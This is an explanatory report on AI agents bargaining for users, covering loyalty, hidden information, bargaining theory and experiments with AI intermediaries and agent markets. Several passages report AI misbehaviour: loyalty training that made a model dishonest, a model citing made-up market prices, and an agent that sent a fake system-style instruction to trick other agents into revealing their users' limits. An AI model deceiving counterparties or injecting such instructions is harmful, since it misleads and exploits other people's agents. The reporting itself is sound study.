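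Loyalty training can also make an agent less honest. Li and Shi write that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, then found that the training had contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic dropped the training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Hua and colleagues trained a small model to haggle, and it learned to cite made-up market prices. Huang and colleagues checked for this problem and did not find it. At most 3.1% of the replies they sampled were false or misleading, and the rates were similar before and after training.

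### What the scores leave out

None of the three studies gives an agent credit for a good result for the counterparty. Li and Shi's instructions for making agents more loyal describe the other party as an adversarial stranger whom the agent has no obligation to help. The two sides in Liu's scenarios bargain over a single number, such as a refund or a rent, so a better deal for the user is usually worse for the counterparty. Huang and colleagues count an advantage for the counterparty only as evidence that the agent failed. They exclude cases where the law requires disclosure and say that the welfare of third parties should take precedence over secrecy, but they do not test whether agents follow that priority.

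Liu's candour check covers only what the agent tells its own user. Liu also wrote a check for false claims to the counterparty, but did not use it in the results.

Huang and colleagues deliberately chose secrets that the agent never needed to reveal to complete its task. Their test therefore cannot show what an agent would do when sharing private information would help both sides. This is the test's most important omission for the question of whether loyalty harms both users.

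### Cooperation and failed loyalty

Revealing a user's price limit doesn't increase the two users' combined gain, though it can look cooperative. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma does increase it, because the other user gains more than the agent's own user loses. If the bike buyer's agent reveals that he would pay $80, the seller's agent can hold out for $80. At that price, the surplus is still $30, but all of it goes to the seller.

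Much of what looks like cooperation between current agents is probably failed loyalty of this kind. The agents in Microsoft's test closed nearly every deal, but the sellers gained what the buyers lost. Leaking doesn't reliably help to close a deal. When Liu added the sentence revealing the limit to the two models' messages, their deal rates fell by 11 and 18 percentage points, at least against a counterparty scripted to exploit it. When Tewolde and colleagues gave models a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs spelled out, all of them defected. These were different models, but the contrast suggests that agents give things away in conversation by mistake or out of habit, not because they have worked out that sharing would benefit both sides.

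If so, fixing these failures could make the dilemma worse. Loyal agents would no longer share useful information by accident, so they would reach mutual defection more often, even with the same payoffs. This is an inference, because these studies score an agent by what it gets for its own user, and none reports how the two users fare together when both agents become more loyal.

Some results suggest that loyalty can harm users. When Liu gave Li and Shi's loyalty instructions to Qwen3.5-9B, breaches of confidentiality fell from 54% of negotiations to 35%, but deals also fell from 59% to 26%, and the user's average score dropped from 0.13 to 0.04. Most of the scenarios allowed a deal within the user's limits, so many of the lost deals would have been worth making. In Hua and colleagues' scheduling task, an agent trained to hold out for its user's preferred times booked a meeting in 74% of cases,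 compared with 92% for a model without that training. The trained agent's user did better on average, but more of the people asking for a meeting didn't get one.

Other results suggest the opposite. Hua and colleagues used a game in which two agents divide books, hats and balls that each values differently. They compared an agent trained to imitate examples with one trained only through rewards for its results. The imitating agent failed to reach a deal in 4.5% of games, compared with 0.5% for the rewarded agent. The rewarded agent held on to what its user valued most and was less likely to repeat the same demand until the other side walked away. This skill can help both users, because each can give up what matters less to them.

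The effect of loyalty training may therefore depend on what the agent learns to hide. A tenant's agent should keep her maximum rent secret, but if it also hides her wish to move in early, it can't trade an early date for a longer lease. Yet a landlord who learns that she has to move soon could charge her more. Huang and colleagues count an urgent deadline as a secret to protect, which would be right in many negotiations. The agent has to decide whether to reveal such a fact before it knows whether the other side will exploit it or offer a trade.

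## What hiding information costs both sides, and what a neutral intermediary recovers

A loyal agent has reason to keep its user's limit secret and to bargain as if that limit were tighter than it is. When both agents do this, some sales fail even though both users wanted them.

### Why a loyal bargainer exaggerates

Chatterjee and Samuelson built a simple model of this problem in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). A seller has one item that a buyer wants. The most the buyer would pay is her value, *v*, and the least the seller would accept is his cost, *c*. Each side knows its own figure but not the other's. In the simplest version, each figure is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 can stand for $100. The buyer submits a sealed bid and the seller a sealed ask. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, the item sells at the price halfway between them.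 Otherwise there is no sale.

Suppose the seller asks exactly his cost. If a buyer willing to pay up to $90 bids the full $90, she gains $20.25 on average, counting a failed sale as zero. If she bids $60 instead, she misses every sale in which the seller's cost is between $60 and $90, but she pays $15 less in the rest, and her average gain rises to $27.

Bidding below one's value, or asking above one's cost, is known as shading. The best amount depends on a trade-off. A slightly higher bid, *b*, wins a few extra sales, each worth *v* − *b* to the buyer. It also raises the price, by half the increase, in every sale she would have made anyway. If the seller shades too, and his asks are spread evenly upwards from 1/4, the two effects balance when

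*v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4) / 2

so the best bid is 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The seller's problem is the mirror image, and his best ask is 2*c*/3 + 1/4. His asks therefore do start at 1/4, each formula is the best reply to the other, and the two together are a Nash equilibrium. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, point out what this means for trade: the bid reaches the ask only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4.

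If the folding bike's owner would accept $50 and the buyer would pay $80, the buyer's agent bids $61.67, the owner's agent asks $58.33, and the bike sells for $60. If the buyer would pay only $70, his agent bids $55 and there is no sale, although any price between $50 and $70 would leave both users better off.

### Shading as a Prisoner's Dilemma

If both sides are candid, a sale takes place whenever *v* is greater than *c*, which is half the time. Small surpluses are more common than large ones, and the likelihood of a surplus of size *d* is proportional to 1 − *d*. The average surplus, with failed sales again counted as zero, is

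∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/6 ≈ 0.167

If both sides shade, a sale happens only when the surplus is at least 1/4. The same integral, starting from 1/4 instead of 0, gives an expected surplus of 9/64, or about 0.141. Sales happen 28% of the time, so shading prevents 44% of the worthwhile ones. It destroys only 16% of the surplus, because the sales that fail are those with the least to gain.

To see whether the two users are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, we also need the case where only one side shades. Suppose the buyer shades and the seller is candid. The seller's cost is below her bid with probability *b*, and he then gains *b*/4 on average, so his expected gain is *b*²/4. She pays 3*b*/4 on average when she buys, so her expected gain is *vb* − 3*b*²/4. Over all possible buyers, *b*² averages 0.211 and *vb* averages 0.264, so the seller gains 0.053 on average and the buyer gains 0.106. If the seller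 shades and the buyer is candid, their gains are reversed.

| | Seller candid | Seller shades |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer candid** | 0.083, 0.083 | 0.053, 0.106 |
| **Buyer shades** | 0.106, 0.053 | 0.070, 0.070 |

Each cell lists the buyer's expected gain first. Shading raises that gain from 0.083 to 0.106 if the seller is candid, and from 0.053 to 0.070 if the seller also shades. The same is true for the seller. Each side therefore does better by shading, whatever the other does, but if both shade, each gets 0.070 instead of the 0.083 they would get if both were candid. This is a mild Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each user loses $1.30 per encounter.

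Under the formula, a buyer whose value is below 1/4 bids slightly more than the item is worth to her. This is harmless against a seller who shades, because he never asks less than 1/4, but she would sometimes overpay a candid seller. A loyal agent would bid her true value in those cases, which slightly changes the figures for the mixed cases, to 0.052 and 0.107, but leaves the dilemma in place.

All of these figures are averages over many deals, so they can mislead about any single one. In the $50-and-$80 bike sale, shading moved the price from $65 to $60 but did not prevent the sale. Any buyer who would pay more than about $85 expects to gain more when both sides shade than when both are candid. A buyer who would pay nearly $100, for example, rarely loses a sale by shading, and the formula keeps her from ever bidding more than $75. A firm that sends its agents into hundreds of small purchases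 would therefore have reason to sign a pact of candour before it knew the details of each, but someone who already knows that she badly wants a particular house might not.

There are also equilibria other than the one with these formulas. If the seller always asks $100 and the buyer always bids nothing, neither can gain by changing alone, and nothing is ever sold. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes infinitely many equilibria, ranging from the best any procedure could achieve to no gains at all. In the eight experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, though, people captured a large part of the available gains, and their bids roughly followed the straight-line formulas.

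### What no bargaining procedure can achieve

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can completely solve the problem, even if it replaces crude sealed bids with haggling, cleverer rules or an honest broker. Their theorem concerns a buyer and a seller of a single item. Each privately knows what the item is worth to them, and the two values are independent and could lie anywhere within two overlapping ranges. Under these conditions, no procedure can produce a sale every time the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless a third party puts in money or someone takes part despite expecting to lose by it.

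The theorem covers every possible procedure because of a shortcut called the revelation principle. A trusted coordinator could replace any form of bargaining by asking each side for its true figure in confidence, working out what each would have done in equilibrium, and carrying out the result. Neither side would gain by lying, because a profitable lie would mean that a better strategy had been available in the original bargaining. Honest reports to a coordinator can therefore achieve anything that bargaining can achieve in equilibrium. To prove the theorem, it is enough to show that no coordinator who relies on honest reports can arrange every worthwhile sale.

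A neutral AI intermediary would be this kind of coordinator. If it promised a sale whenever *v* exceeded *c*, at a price based on what the two sides told it, each side would have a reason to lie, even if the intermediary kept everything they said secret.

In the example with figures between 0 and 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the buyer's value must exceed the seller's cost by an average of at least 1/2 in the sales that take place. The average would be only 1/3 if every worthwhile sale took place, so some worthwhile sales must fail. The sealed-bid equilibrium averages exactly 1/2, and its expected combined gain of 9/64, counting failed negotiations as zero, is the most any procedure can achieve in equilibrium. Two loyal agents with unlimited skill and time could not exceed that gain if neither could verify what the other told it.

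The loss can be larger with other ranges and probabilities. However, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure always keeps at least half of the surplus that would be available if nobody had anything to hide. It keeps 84% in the example above and hardly more than half in the least favourable cases.

A subsidy would get around the theorem, but in the example it would have to average at least 1/6 per encounter, as much as the whole surplus. It also helps if the two sides commit themselves before they know their own figures. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with procedures that arrange every worthwhile sale without a subsidy, but some people who already knew their figures would expect to lose by taking part. The firm with hundreds of small purchases could accept expected losses on some of them.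 The theorem may also not hold when the figures take only a few separate values. If the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, a sale is worthwhile only when the cost is 1 and the value is 3. A fixed price of 2 produces that sale, and neither side has any reason to lie.

A platform that profits from the gap between what buyers pay and what sellers receive could leave both worse off than ordinary haggling does. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out what a profit-maximizing broker would do if the buyer and seller could trade only through him. He would allow a sale only when *v* exceeded *c* by at least 1/2, which would happen one time in eight. The traders would then gain about 0.021 each on average, compared with 0.070 when they bargain directly and shade their offers.

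### How AI agents fare with private limits

Language models that haggle over several rounds lose fewer sales than the sealed-bid equilibrium predicts. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models negotiate 15,000 times over goods from Craigslist and Amazon, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every model. Each agent knew only its own price limit. The agents had up to ten rounds and could send messages as well as formal offers. When a deal was possible, they reached one in 86% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and its role, compared with 56% in the sealed-bid equilibrium.

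The comparison is loose because the agents could look up past prices for each item, and the sellers' limits varied much less than the buyers', so there was less to guess. The models also may not have been playing an equilibrium, and an agent that gives in too easily completes sales that a better bargainer would have risked losing.

Exaggeration still helped. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at three times its cost on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then made larger concessions than any of them, and it captured 77% of the surplus while closing 96% of possible deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got both the smallest share of the surplus, 24%, and the lowest deal rate, 86%, so conceding quickly did not even help the pair reach a deal. Stubbornness also lost deals. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded least as a seller and lost about 8% of possible sales,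 more than any other seller.

These models are all more than a year old, and a newer one might better judge how far it can push without losing the sale. But it could just as easily use that skill to get more from the other side as to save the sale. When AI agents haggle only over price, the evidence suggests that hiding information from each other leaves them worse off, though probably not by much.

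### A trade that secrecy hides

Secrecy can do more damage when a deal has several terms. In an invented example, a buyer needs a web domain in time for a product launch, and the two sides are heading for a price of $2,500, with the usual transfer in a month. A transfer this week would be worth an extra $600 to the buyer and $100 to the seller, who would like to finish the sale and be paid sooner. If the contract specified a transfer this week, the pair would be $700 better off and neither would have given anything up.

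But while the price is open, neither agent wants to mention a quick transfer. A seller who knew about the launch could hold out until the buyer gave in, and might get another $1,000 from her, which is more than the quick transfer is worth. A buyer who knew that the seller was eager might push the price down by $300. So both agents keep quiet, and the contract allows a month for the transfer. When shading kills a sale, the users at least know that they have no deal. Here both users are content with their deal and never learn about the $700 they missed.

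Human negotiators often miss terms that both sides want. Thompson and Hrebec's (1996) review of 32 studies, cited in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, found that one agreement in five left out an outcome that both parties preferred. This happens partly because negotiators keep secrets, but also because they tend to assume that whatever is good for the other side is bad for them, and because working out a good package of terms is hard. A capable AI agent might reason better, but it would still have the same incentive to hide information such as its user's launch date.

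### Settling first and improving the deal afterwards

Howard Raiffa, a Harvard negotiation scholar, proposed a remedy in 1985 that he called post-settlement settlement. The parties first reach a deal as usual. A neutral third party then talks to each of them in confidence and proposes a new deal, which replaces the old one only if both accept it. Weiss's *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* describes a simpler form, in which the parties pause before carrying out their agreement and ask each other whether they could improve it for both.

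The order matters because, before the price is fixed, the seller can use the buyer's launch date to demand a higher one. Afterwards he cannot, since the agreed deal stands unless she consents to a new one. She can then mention the launch, and he can admit that he would also like to finish quickly. At worst, they keep the deal they already have.

In an experiment with procurement auctions, Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang (2020) found that suppliers often withheld useful information until they had won. The suppliers knew which project location the buyer valued most, and it was also the cheapest for them to serve. If they recommended it before the auction, competition could drive down the price, but a supplier who recommended it after winning could keep the savings. Only 42% of bidders recommended the location before the auction, while 94% of winners did so afterwards.

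Settling first protects what each side already has, but it does not make both sides honest when they divide any further gains. The second stage is still partly a negotiation, although it starts from a better fallback. The seller must also agree to the quick transfer, so he could refuse it unless the buyer paid him. That threat is weak when he wants a quick transfer himself, and weaker still if the intermediary makes a single proposal that each side can only accept or reject. It is stronger when a change would leave one side worse off. For example, a landlord who would lose $100 by letting a tenant move in early could tell the intermediary that he would lose $250, and then the reasoning behind the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies again.

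### Why earlier software achieved little

Computers have been able to propose such improvements since the 1990s. Rangaswamy and Shell tested a program called Negotiation Assistant in *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations* (1997). Each user scored the possible terms by importance, and the program used those scores to rate every offer for that user. Of the 68 pairs who used the program, 29 found a deal that exploited their different priorities, compared with 4 of the 34 pairs who negotiated face to face or by email.

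The program was much less successful when it suggested improvements after a deal. Of 14 pairs that were offered suggestions because their deal could have been better for both sides, six reopened the deal and three improved it. A later web-based system, Inspire, did no better. Of 163 pairs whose deal could have been better for both sides, 52 entered the post-settlement phase and 21 improved their deal.

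Yang and Nyarko, who collected these figures in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, blame the design of the software more than the idea. Both systems relied on scores that people entered before negotiating. Users of Negotiation Assistant said their preferences had changed during the negotiation, which made the suggestions unattractive, and Inspire did not let people update their scores. The two sides also had to start negotiating again to get an improvement. Some found that this brought back the unpleasantness of haggling, and only about half of the pairs who entered Inspire's second phase exchanged at least two messages.

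### An experiment with a language model in the middle

A language model can avoid these problems by asking people in ordinary conversation what they want, after they have made a deal, and then drafting new terms. Yang and Nyarko tested this in January 2026 with 344 Americans, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In the scenario, the seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer ran a small business. Each participant earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3 based on how good the final deal was for them. They were told they were not competing for the bonus, so both members of a pair could earn a high one.

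In half of the design, pairs negotiated by text chat as usual, and any deal they made was final. In the other half, once a pair had agreed, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each person separately for three minutes. It could see the deal and the chat, but it could see the private instructions describing a person's situation only if that person chose to share them. The model then received both interviews and wrote a replacement deal, which each person accepted or rejected in private.

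Both people accepted the replacement in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). In nine pairs only one person did, and in one pair neither did. People in the pairs with an intermediary rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the ordinary negotiations. They also thought the deal was fairer and were happier with the process.

The model kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 pairs and changed it in the other two. Every replacement deal included terms other than price, compared with only 12 of the 75 original deals, even though the offer form had a space for them. Nearly all of the replacements set a closing date or payment method, and most specified who would handle the transfer and pay the fees. This fits the idea that people will discuss other terms more freely once the price is safe.

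The result could also have arisen because people doing a short online task may not have thought about who pays a transfer fee, and a checklist might have reminded them just as well. Yang and Nyarko did not compare the intermediary with a checklist, or with an adviser who worked for one side only, so the experiment cannot separate the value of confidentiality from the value of help with drafting. This matters for AI agents because a good agent would already know which terms a contract should cover, so an intermediary would help only with the information the agent had been hiding.

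Acceptance is also weaker evidence of a Pareto improvement than it may seem. Nobody scored the deals against the participants' real interests, and people may accept a plausible list of extra terms without much thought. The AI interviewer could suggest terms, and many of its ideas did not appeal to participants. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews, but only 29 of the 105 people who took a clear or mixed position on it wanted it. People in the ordinary negotiations had no second conversation, so some of the 0.74-point difference in satisfaction may come from the attention, or from having been told that an AI system would look for "win-win" improvements.

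### Intermediaries in a dispute

Raiffa's procedure needs a deal to start from. When the parties are angry and have no deal, an AI intermediary seems to help less, even if it already knows what both sides want. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, set up 164 disputes over a basketball jersey that the buyer thought was the wrong one. A person played the seller, and GPT-4o played the buyer. Some pairs had GPT-5 as a mediator, some had an untrained person, and some had nobody. (These mediators only made suggestions. In game theory, a mediator can be someone to whom the players hand over the decision itself.)

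GPT-5 and the human mediators could both see how much each side cared about the refund, the reviews and an apology, but GPT-5 used this information far more. It suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators, and the sellers' messages became less angry after it intervened. In disputes where the two sides had different priorities, it also seemed to get better results for the pair than the human mediators did, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The pair walked away without a deal in 47% of disputes with GPT-5, 58% with a human mediator and 54% without a mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

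The software gave the mediators in this experiment the parties' preferences, so they did not have to win anyone's confidence. Real disputants would have to decide what to tell a mediator before anything was agreed, which is when, according to Myerson and Satterthwaite, they have the most reason to exaggerate. A mediator who knew less would presumably have done worse.

### If agents expect a second stage

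Yang and Nyarko studied people in one scenario with small stakes. If AI agents did the bargaining, they would have to be willing to confide in the intermediary, and an agent with strict orders to keep its user's deadline secret might refuse and lose the benefit. Current agents also leak secrets in conversation, so users would want to know that the intermediary did not. Even a discreet intermediary reveals something through its proposals. A seller who sees a draft with a transfer this week can guess that the buyer is in a hurry. If the buyer rejects the draft for some other reason, the seller will still remember this the next time they negotiate.

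The harder problem is that both sides may bargain differently if they know a second stage will follow. The instructions told participants about it before they began. There is no sign that they left terms out on purpose, since 16% of their original deals contained terms other than price, compared with 10% in the ordinary negotiations. But they went through the procedure only once, so they had little chance to learn how to exploit it.

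A firm whose agents went through this process thousands of times might quickly learn to exploit it. Its agent could insist on a two-month transfer in the first deal, even if the firm would rather finish this week, and then ask for something in return for shortening it. If the other side's agent did the same with a different term, both users would enter the second stage with a worse deal than they would have made without the intermediary, which would then spend part of its effort repairing that damage. A rule against changing the price in the second stage would make this tactic less profitable, but it would also block some real improvements. The landlord who loses $100 from an early move-in needs to recover that money, and not every tenant can offer a longer lease in return.

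## What happened when AI agents bargained for people

A deal can leave both users better off than no deal and still get them less than better agents would have. In most experiments so far, agents reached deals that were better than no deal. How much possible gain they missed, and which user lost out as a result, varied much more.

### A market run by agents

For Project Deal, Anthropic recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Its model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on their own. In the run whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

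Both sides of a typical deal probably gained compared with not trading. Employees rated the deals for fairness on a 7-point scale, where 4 meant that the deal favoured neither side. The ratings averaged close to 4, and 46% of employees said they would pay for such a service. But Anthropic did not measure how much each side gained or run a market where employees bargained for themselves, so we can't tell whether the agents did better or worse than their users would have. At least one purchase probably created little value. An agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake that a perfectly loyal agent could make after a ten-minute interview.

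Anthropic ran the market three more times in parallel, for research only. In one run, every agent again used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less than buyers with Haiku. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One buyer paid $65 for a folding bike when Opus represented the seller, but $38 for the same bike when Haiku did.

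The extra money came from other users. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Those deals may have created value, if Opus found worthwhile trades that Haiku missed, or only shifted it from other users, if Opus users got to the same trades first. Since agents chose whom to deal with, some of the price difference may also come from Opus finding better opportunities rather than haggling better.

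The users of the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. They rated Haiku's deals about as fair as Opus's (4.06 and 4.05). This is not very surprising, because someone who sells a bike for $38 has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65.

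Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, while others asked them to be nice to colleagues. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

Instructions may still matter. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and were spending their employer's money, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. With 69 people, a modest effect could also have gone undetected.

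### Unequal agents and a fixed gain

The same kind of transfer occurred in simulated markets, with more money at stake. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of cars, electronics and homes, with every model playing both buyer and seller against every other. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. To measure the financial effect of unequal agents, they started with DeepSeek-R1, one of the better negotiators at the time, on both sides, then replaced one side with a weaker model.

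Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more than buyers with R1, and sellers with a weaker agent received 7% to 14% less than sellers with R1. Only the price was negotiable, so this too was a transfer between buyer and seller. These percentages come from only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and all of the models are now old. A similar gap appeared between Opus and Haiku in a market with real goods, which matters more than the exact figures.

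Picking a generally capable model doesn't reliably keep a user off the losing side. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over wholesale contracts. OpenAI's stronger model, GPT-5.2, got a larger share of the surplus than GPT-5-mini, whether it was buying or selling. But when Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, sold to the other two companies' best models, it kept only 27% of the surplus, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer against its rivals' best models.

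Liang and Xu do not know why the companies' models differ. Qwen3-Max reached a deal in all of these matches, so a firm that tracked only how often its agent closed a sale would have missed the problem.

### Pushing hard and losing the deal

Users as a group lose when an agent bargains so hard that the other side walks away. If unequal agents only moved money between users, the group would lose nothing.

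In the negotiation competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, every agent used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between agents came from their instructions, which 278 participants wrote. Another model rated each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests), and an agent could be high in both. The agents then met in more than 180,000 negotiations over a lease, a job contract or the price of household goods. Both sides earned nothing if a price negotiation failed, and 500 points each, out of a possible 3,500, if a lease or job negotiation failed.

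Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, though they earned fewer points per lease or job deal than colder agents. Dominant agents got more out of each deal, but their conversations ran longer, and long conversations more often ended with no deal.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. One participant told an agent called "The Art of the Deal" to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much for its own side. Another participant told "Therapist 2.0" to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned from listening to get as much value as possible from the deal. That agent did well for itself and also increased the two sides' combined gain.

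Warmth therefore helped both users, and an agent could be warm without being less loyal. An agent serves its user well when it gives up a few points in each deal to avoid losing several deals altogether. Dominance is more troubling. In the price negotiations, dominant agents did better on average, even with every failed deal counted as zero, so their users had good reason to want them. But the extra money came from the other side, and both users lost the whole surplus whenever a deal failed.

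It is less clear how much dominance reduced joint gains. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that it undermined value creation and made failure more likely, but they also report that its effects on outcomes other than value claimed were not statistically significant. Styles were not assigned at random, so participants who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways, which could explain the warmth results. GPT-4o-mini was also a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might react less to warmth or dominance.

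Another agent in the competition tricked its counterparts with a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked them to list three offers, from their opening bid to their best and final one, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. The other agents answered, giving away their users' secrets, and the agent used this information to claim a great deal of value. Its counterparts rated the experience among the worst in the competition.

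The agent that earned the most points in the lease and job negotiations prepared for each one by privately working through its goals, the importance of each issue, the other side's likely priorities and the point at which it should walk away. It also ranked in the 99th percentile for joint gain, and its counterparts gave it the second-highest ratings of any agent. It was as loyal as any entry in the competition and also left the other side better off, which was possible because these deals had several terms to trade.

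### When delegation helped the whole group

People who bargain for themselves also miss trades, so even imperfect agents might do better. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Choose Your Agent* with 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. The group's score was its total gain as a share of the largest gain possible.

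Every participant played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- An adviser recommended a move, which the player could accept or change.
- A coach commented on a move the player had drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

Using the help was optional on every turn, and nobody could see whether the other players were using it.

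Groups of people without AI had scored 0.537 in an earlier experiment. Access to a delegate raised the score by an estimated 0.084. The adviser and the coach raised it by 0.006 and 0.026, increases indistinguishable from no effect.

The estimate for the delegate is probably too high. It implies that groups using the delegate scored about 0.62, but groups made up entirely of agents scored only 0.595 in simulation, and participants used the delegate for only about half of their proposals. The result is also not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and it may not extend to other AI agents. *Choose Your Agent* used an agent that its designers had tuned to beat the human score, while *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) reports that 216 people and several language models achieved similar total gains in bargaining games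 of this type.

There is no sign that the delegates' users gained at the other players' expense. Players who had access to a delegate but never used it to make a proposal ended up with 22% more than players in the earlier experiment, and slightly more than the players who did use it. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest that the delegates gave everyone better offers to choose from, because people tend to propose small, even swaps while the delegates proposed larger and more valuable ones.

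That explanation does not fully account for the results of the adviser games. Trades that began with an AI proposal were almost as valuable in those games as in the delegate games, yet players who ignored the adviser did no better than players in the earlier experiment. If good AI proposals help players who don't use the AI, they should have helped in both. The researchers acknowledge that some of the difference may come from skilled players choosing to bargain by hand when the only alternative was a delegate.

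Only 19% of participants said they would choose the delegate if they played again, compared with 44% for the adviser. Many wanted to stay in control, and some did not trust the AI. Their caution was reasonable, since nobody had told them that the agent played better than people do. But control had a drawback, because players who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29% of the time, and they more often shrank the trade than enlarged it. The time limit may also have made the adviser look worse than it was, since the model took more than ten seconds of a 60-second turn and left players less time to consider its advice.

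Zhu, Thain and colleagues call the result a "social dilemma of adoption", in which people's reluctance to give up control keeps the group from an outcome that would be better for everyone. People who delegate seem to gain chips themselves, so judged by chips alone, this isn't a social dilemma in the usual sense. The researchers acknowledge this by describing the barrier as psychological.

Delegation can become a real social dilemma if people value control. Suppose that delegating earns a player 2 and each of the other two players 1, but that giving up control feels to her like losing 3. Whatever the others do, delegating leaves her worse off by 1, so she keeps control. If all three players reason this way, nobody gains anything, even though delegating together would earn each of them 4 from trading at a loss of 3 in control, for a net gain of 1. The experiment did not measure how much people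 valued control, so we don't know whether they faced this dilemma or had underestimated the agent.

The dilemma in this example is also the reverse of the one between loyal agents, because the users all lose by not letting their agents act for them.

### Errors that better models can fix

When two agents fail to claim all the available surplus, they may lack skill, or each may be protecting its own user. Better models should reduce losses caused by a lack of skill, but may not reduce those caused by agents protecting their users.

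Some losses are plainly errors. In the simulated consumer market, Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases when buying and sold below cost in about 8% when selling. The rates for the better models were mostly under 3%. In one setting, the buyer's budget was 80% of the seller's wholesale cost, so no price could satisfy both users' limits. The agents should have walked away, but some made a deal anyway, and others kept haggling until they ran out of rounds.

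Generous budgets also led to worse deals for buyers. Some buyers' agents revealed a budget above the retail price and then paid more than retail. Agents with more to spend also tended to accept the first offer within their budget, and their discounts were up to nine percentage points smaller. These results aren't evidence that loyalty is self-defeating, because each of these agents failed its own user, usually to the other user's benefit.

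A deal that is merely worse than it could have been is harder to classify. Liang and Xu do it by comparing real agents with the theoretical equilibrium, in which both sides pursue only their own interests and make no mistakes. Any loss that remains in equilibrium comes from self-interest and private information, and loyalty does not require agents to lose more than that.

In the scenario, a retailer knows whether demand for a product is high or low, but its supplier does not. The two sides have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. If the supplier moves first, it makes an offer that a retailer with high demand will accept. A retailer with low demand rejects the offer and proposes a smaller order in the second round. Private information therefore causes a short delay, but the two sides lose almost no surplus by choosing the wrong quantity or failing to reach a deal.

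Real agents took longer and got slightly less. The table shows the results when each of nine models negotiated with a copy of itself.

| | Deals reached | Share of possible surplus | Average rounds | Contracts that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Older baseline models | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
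| Theoretical equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 1.25 | none |

On average, the agents missed 4.6% of the surplus. Poor terms in otherwise sensible contracts accounted for 63% of that loss, failed deals for 24%, and contracts that lost money for one side for 12%. The agents had explicit instructions to reject money-losing contracts, and most of those that signed one had overestimated how much the retailer would earn. Nearly all of these contracts involved two models that do not reason step by step before answering, and such mistakes are already disappearing.

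Some of the poor terms may come from loyalty. Retailers with high demand sometimes pretended to have low demand to get a better price, and on average they ordered 7% less than the quantity that was best for the pair. Liang and Xu caution that this does not prove the pretence caused the shortfall. In any case, the flagship models missed only 1.1% of the total surplus, so loyalty can't have reduced their users' combined gains by more than that, leaving aside any harm from delay.

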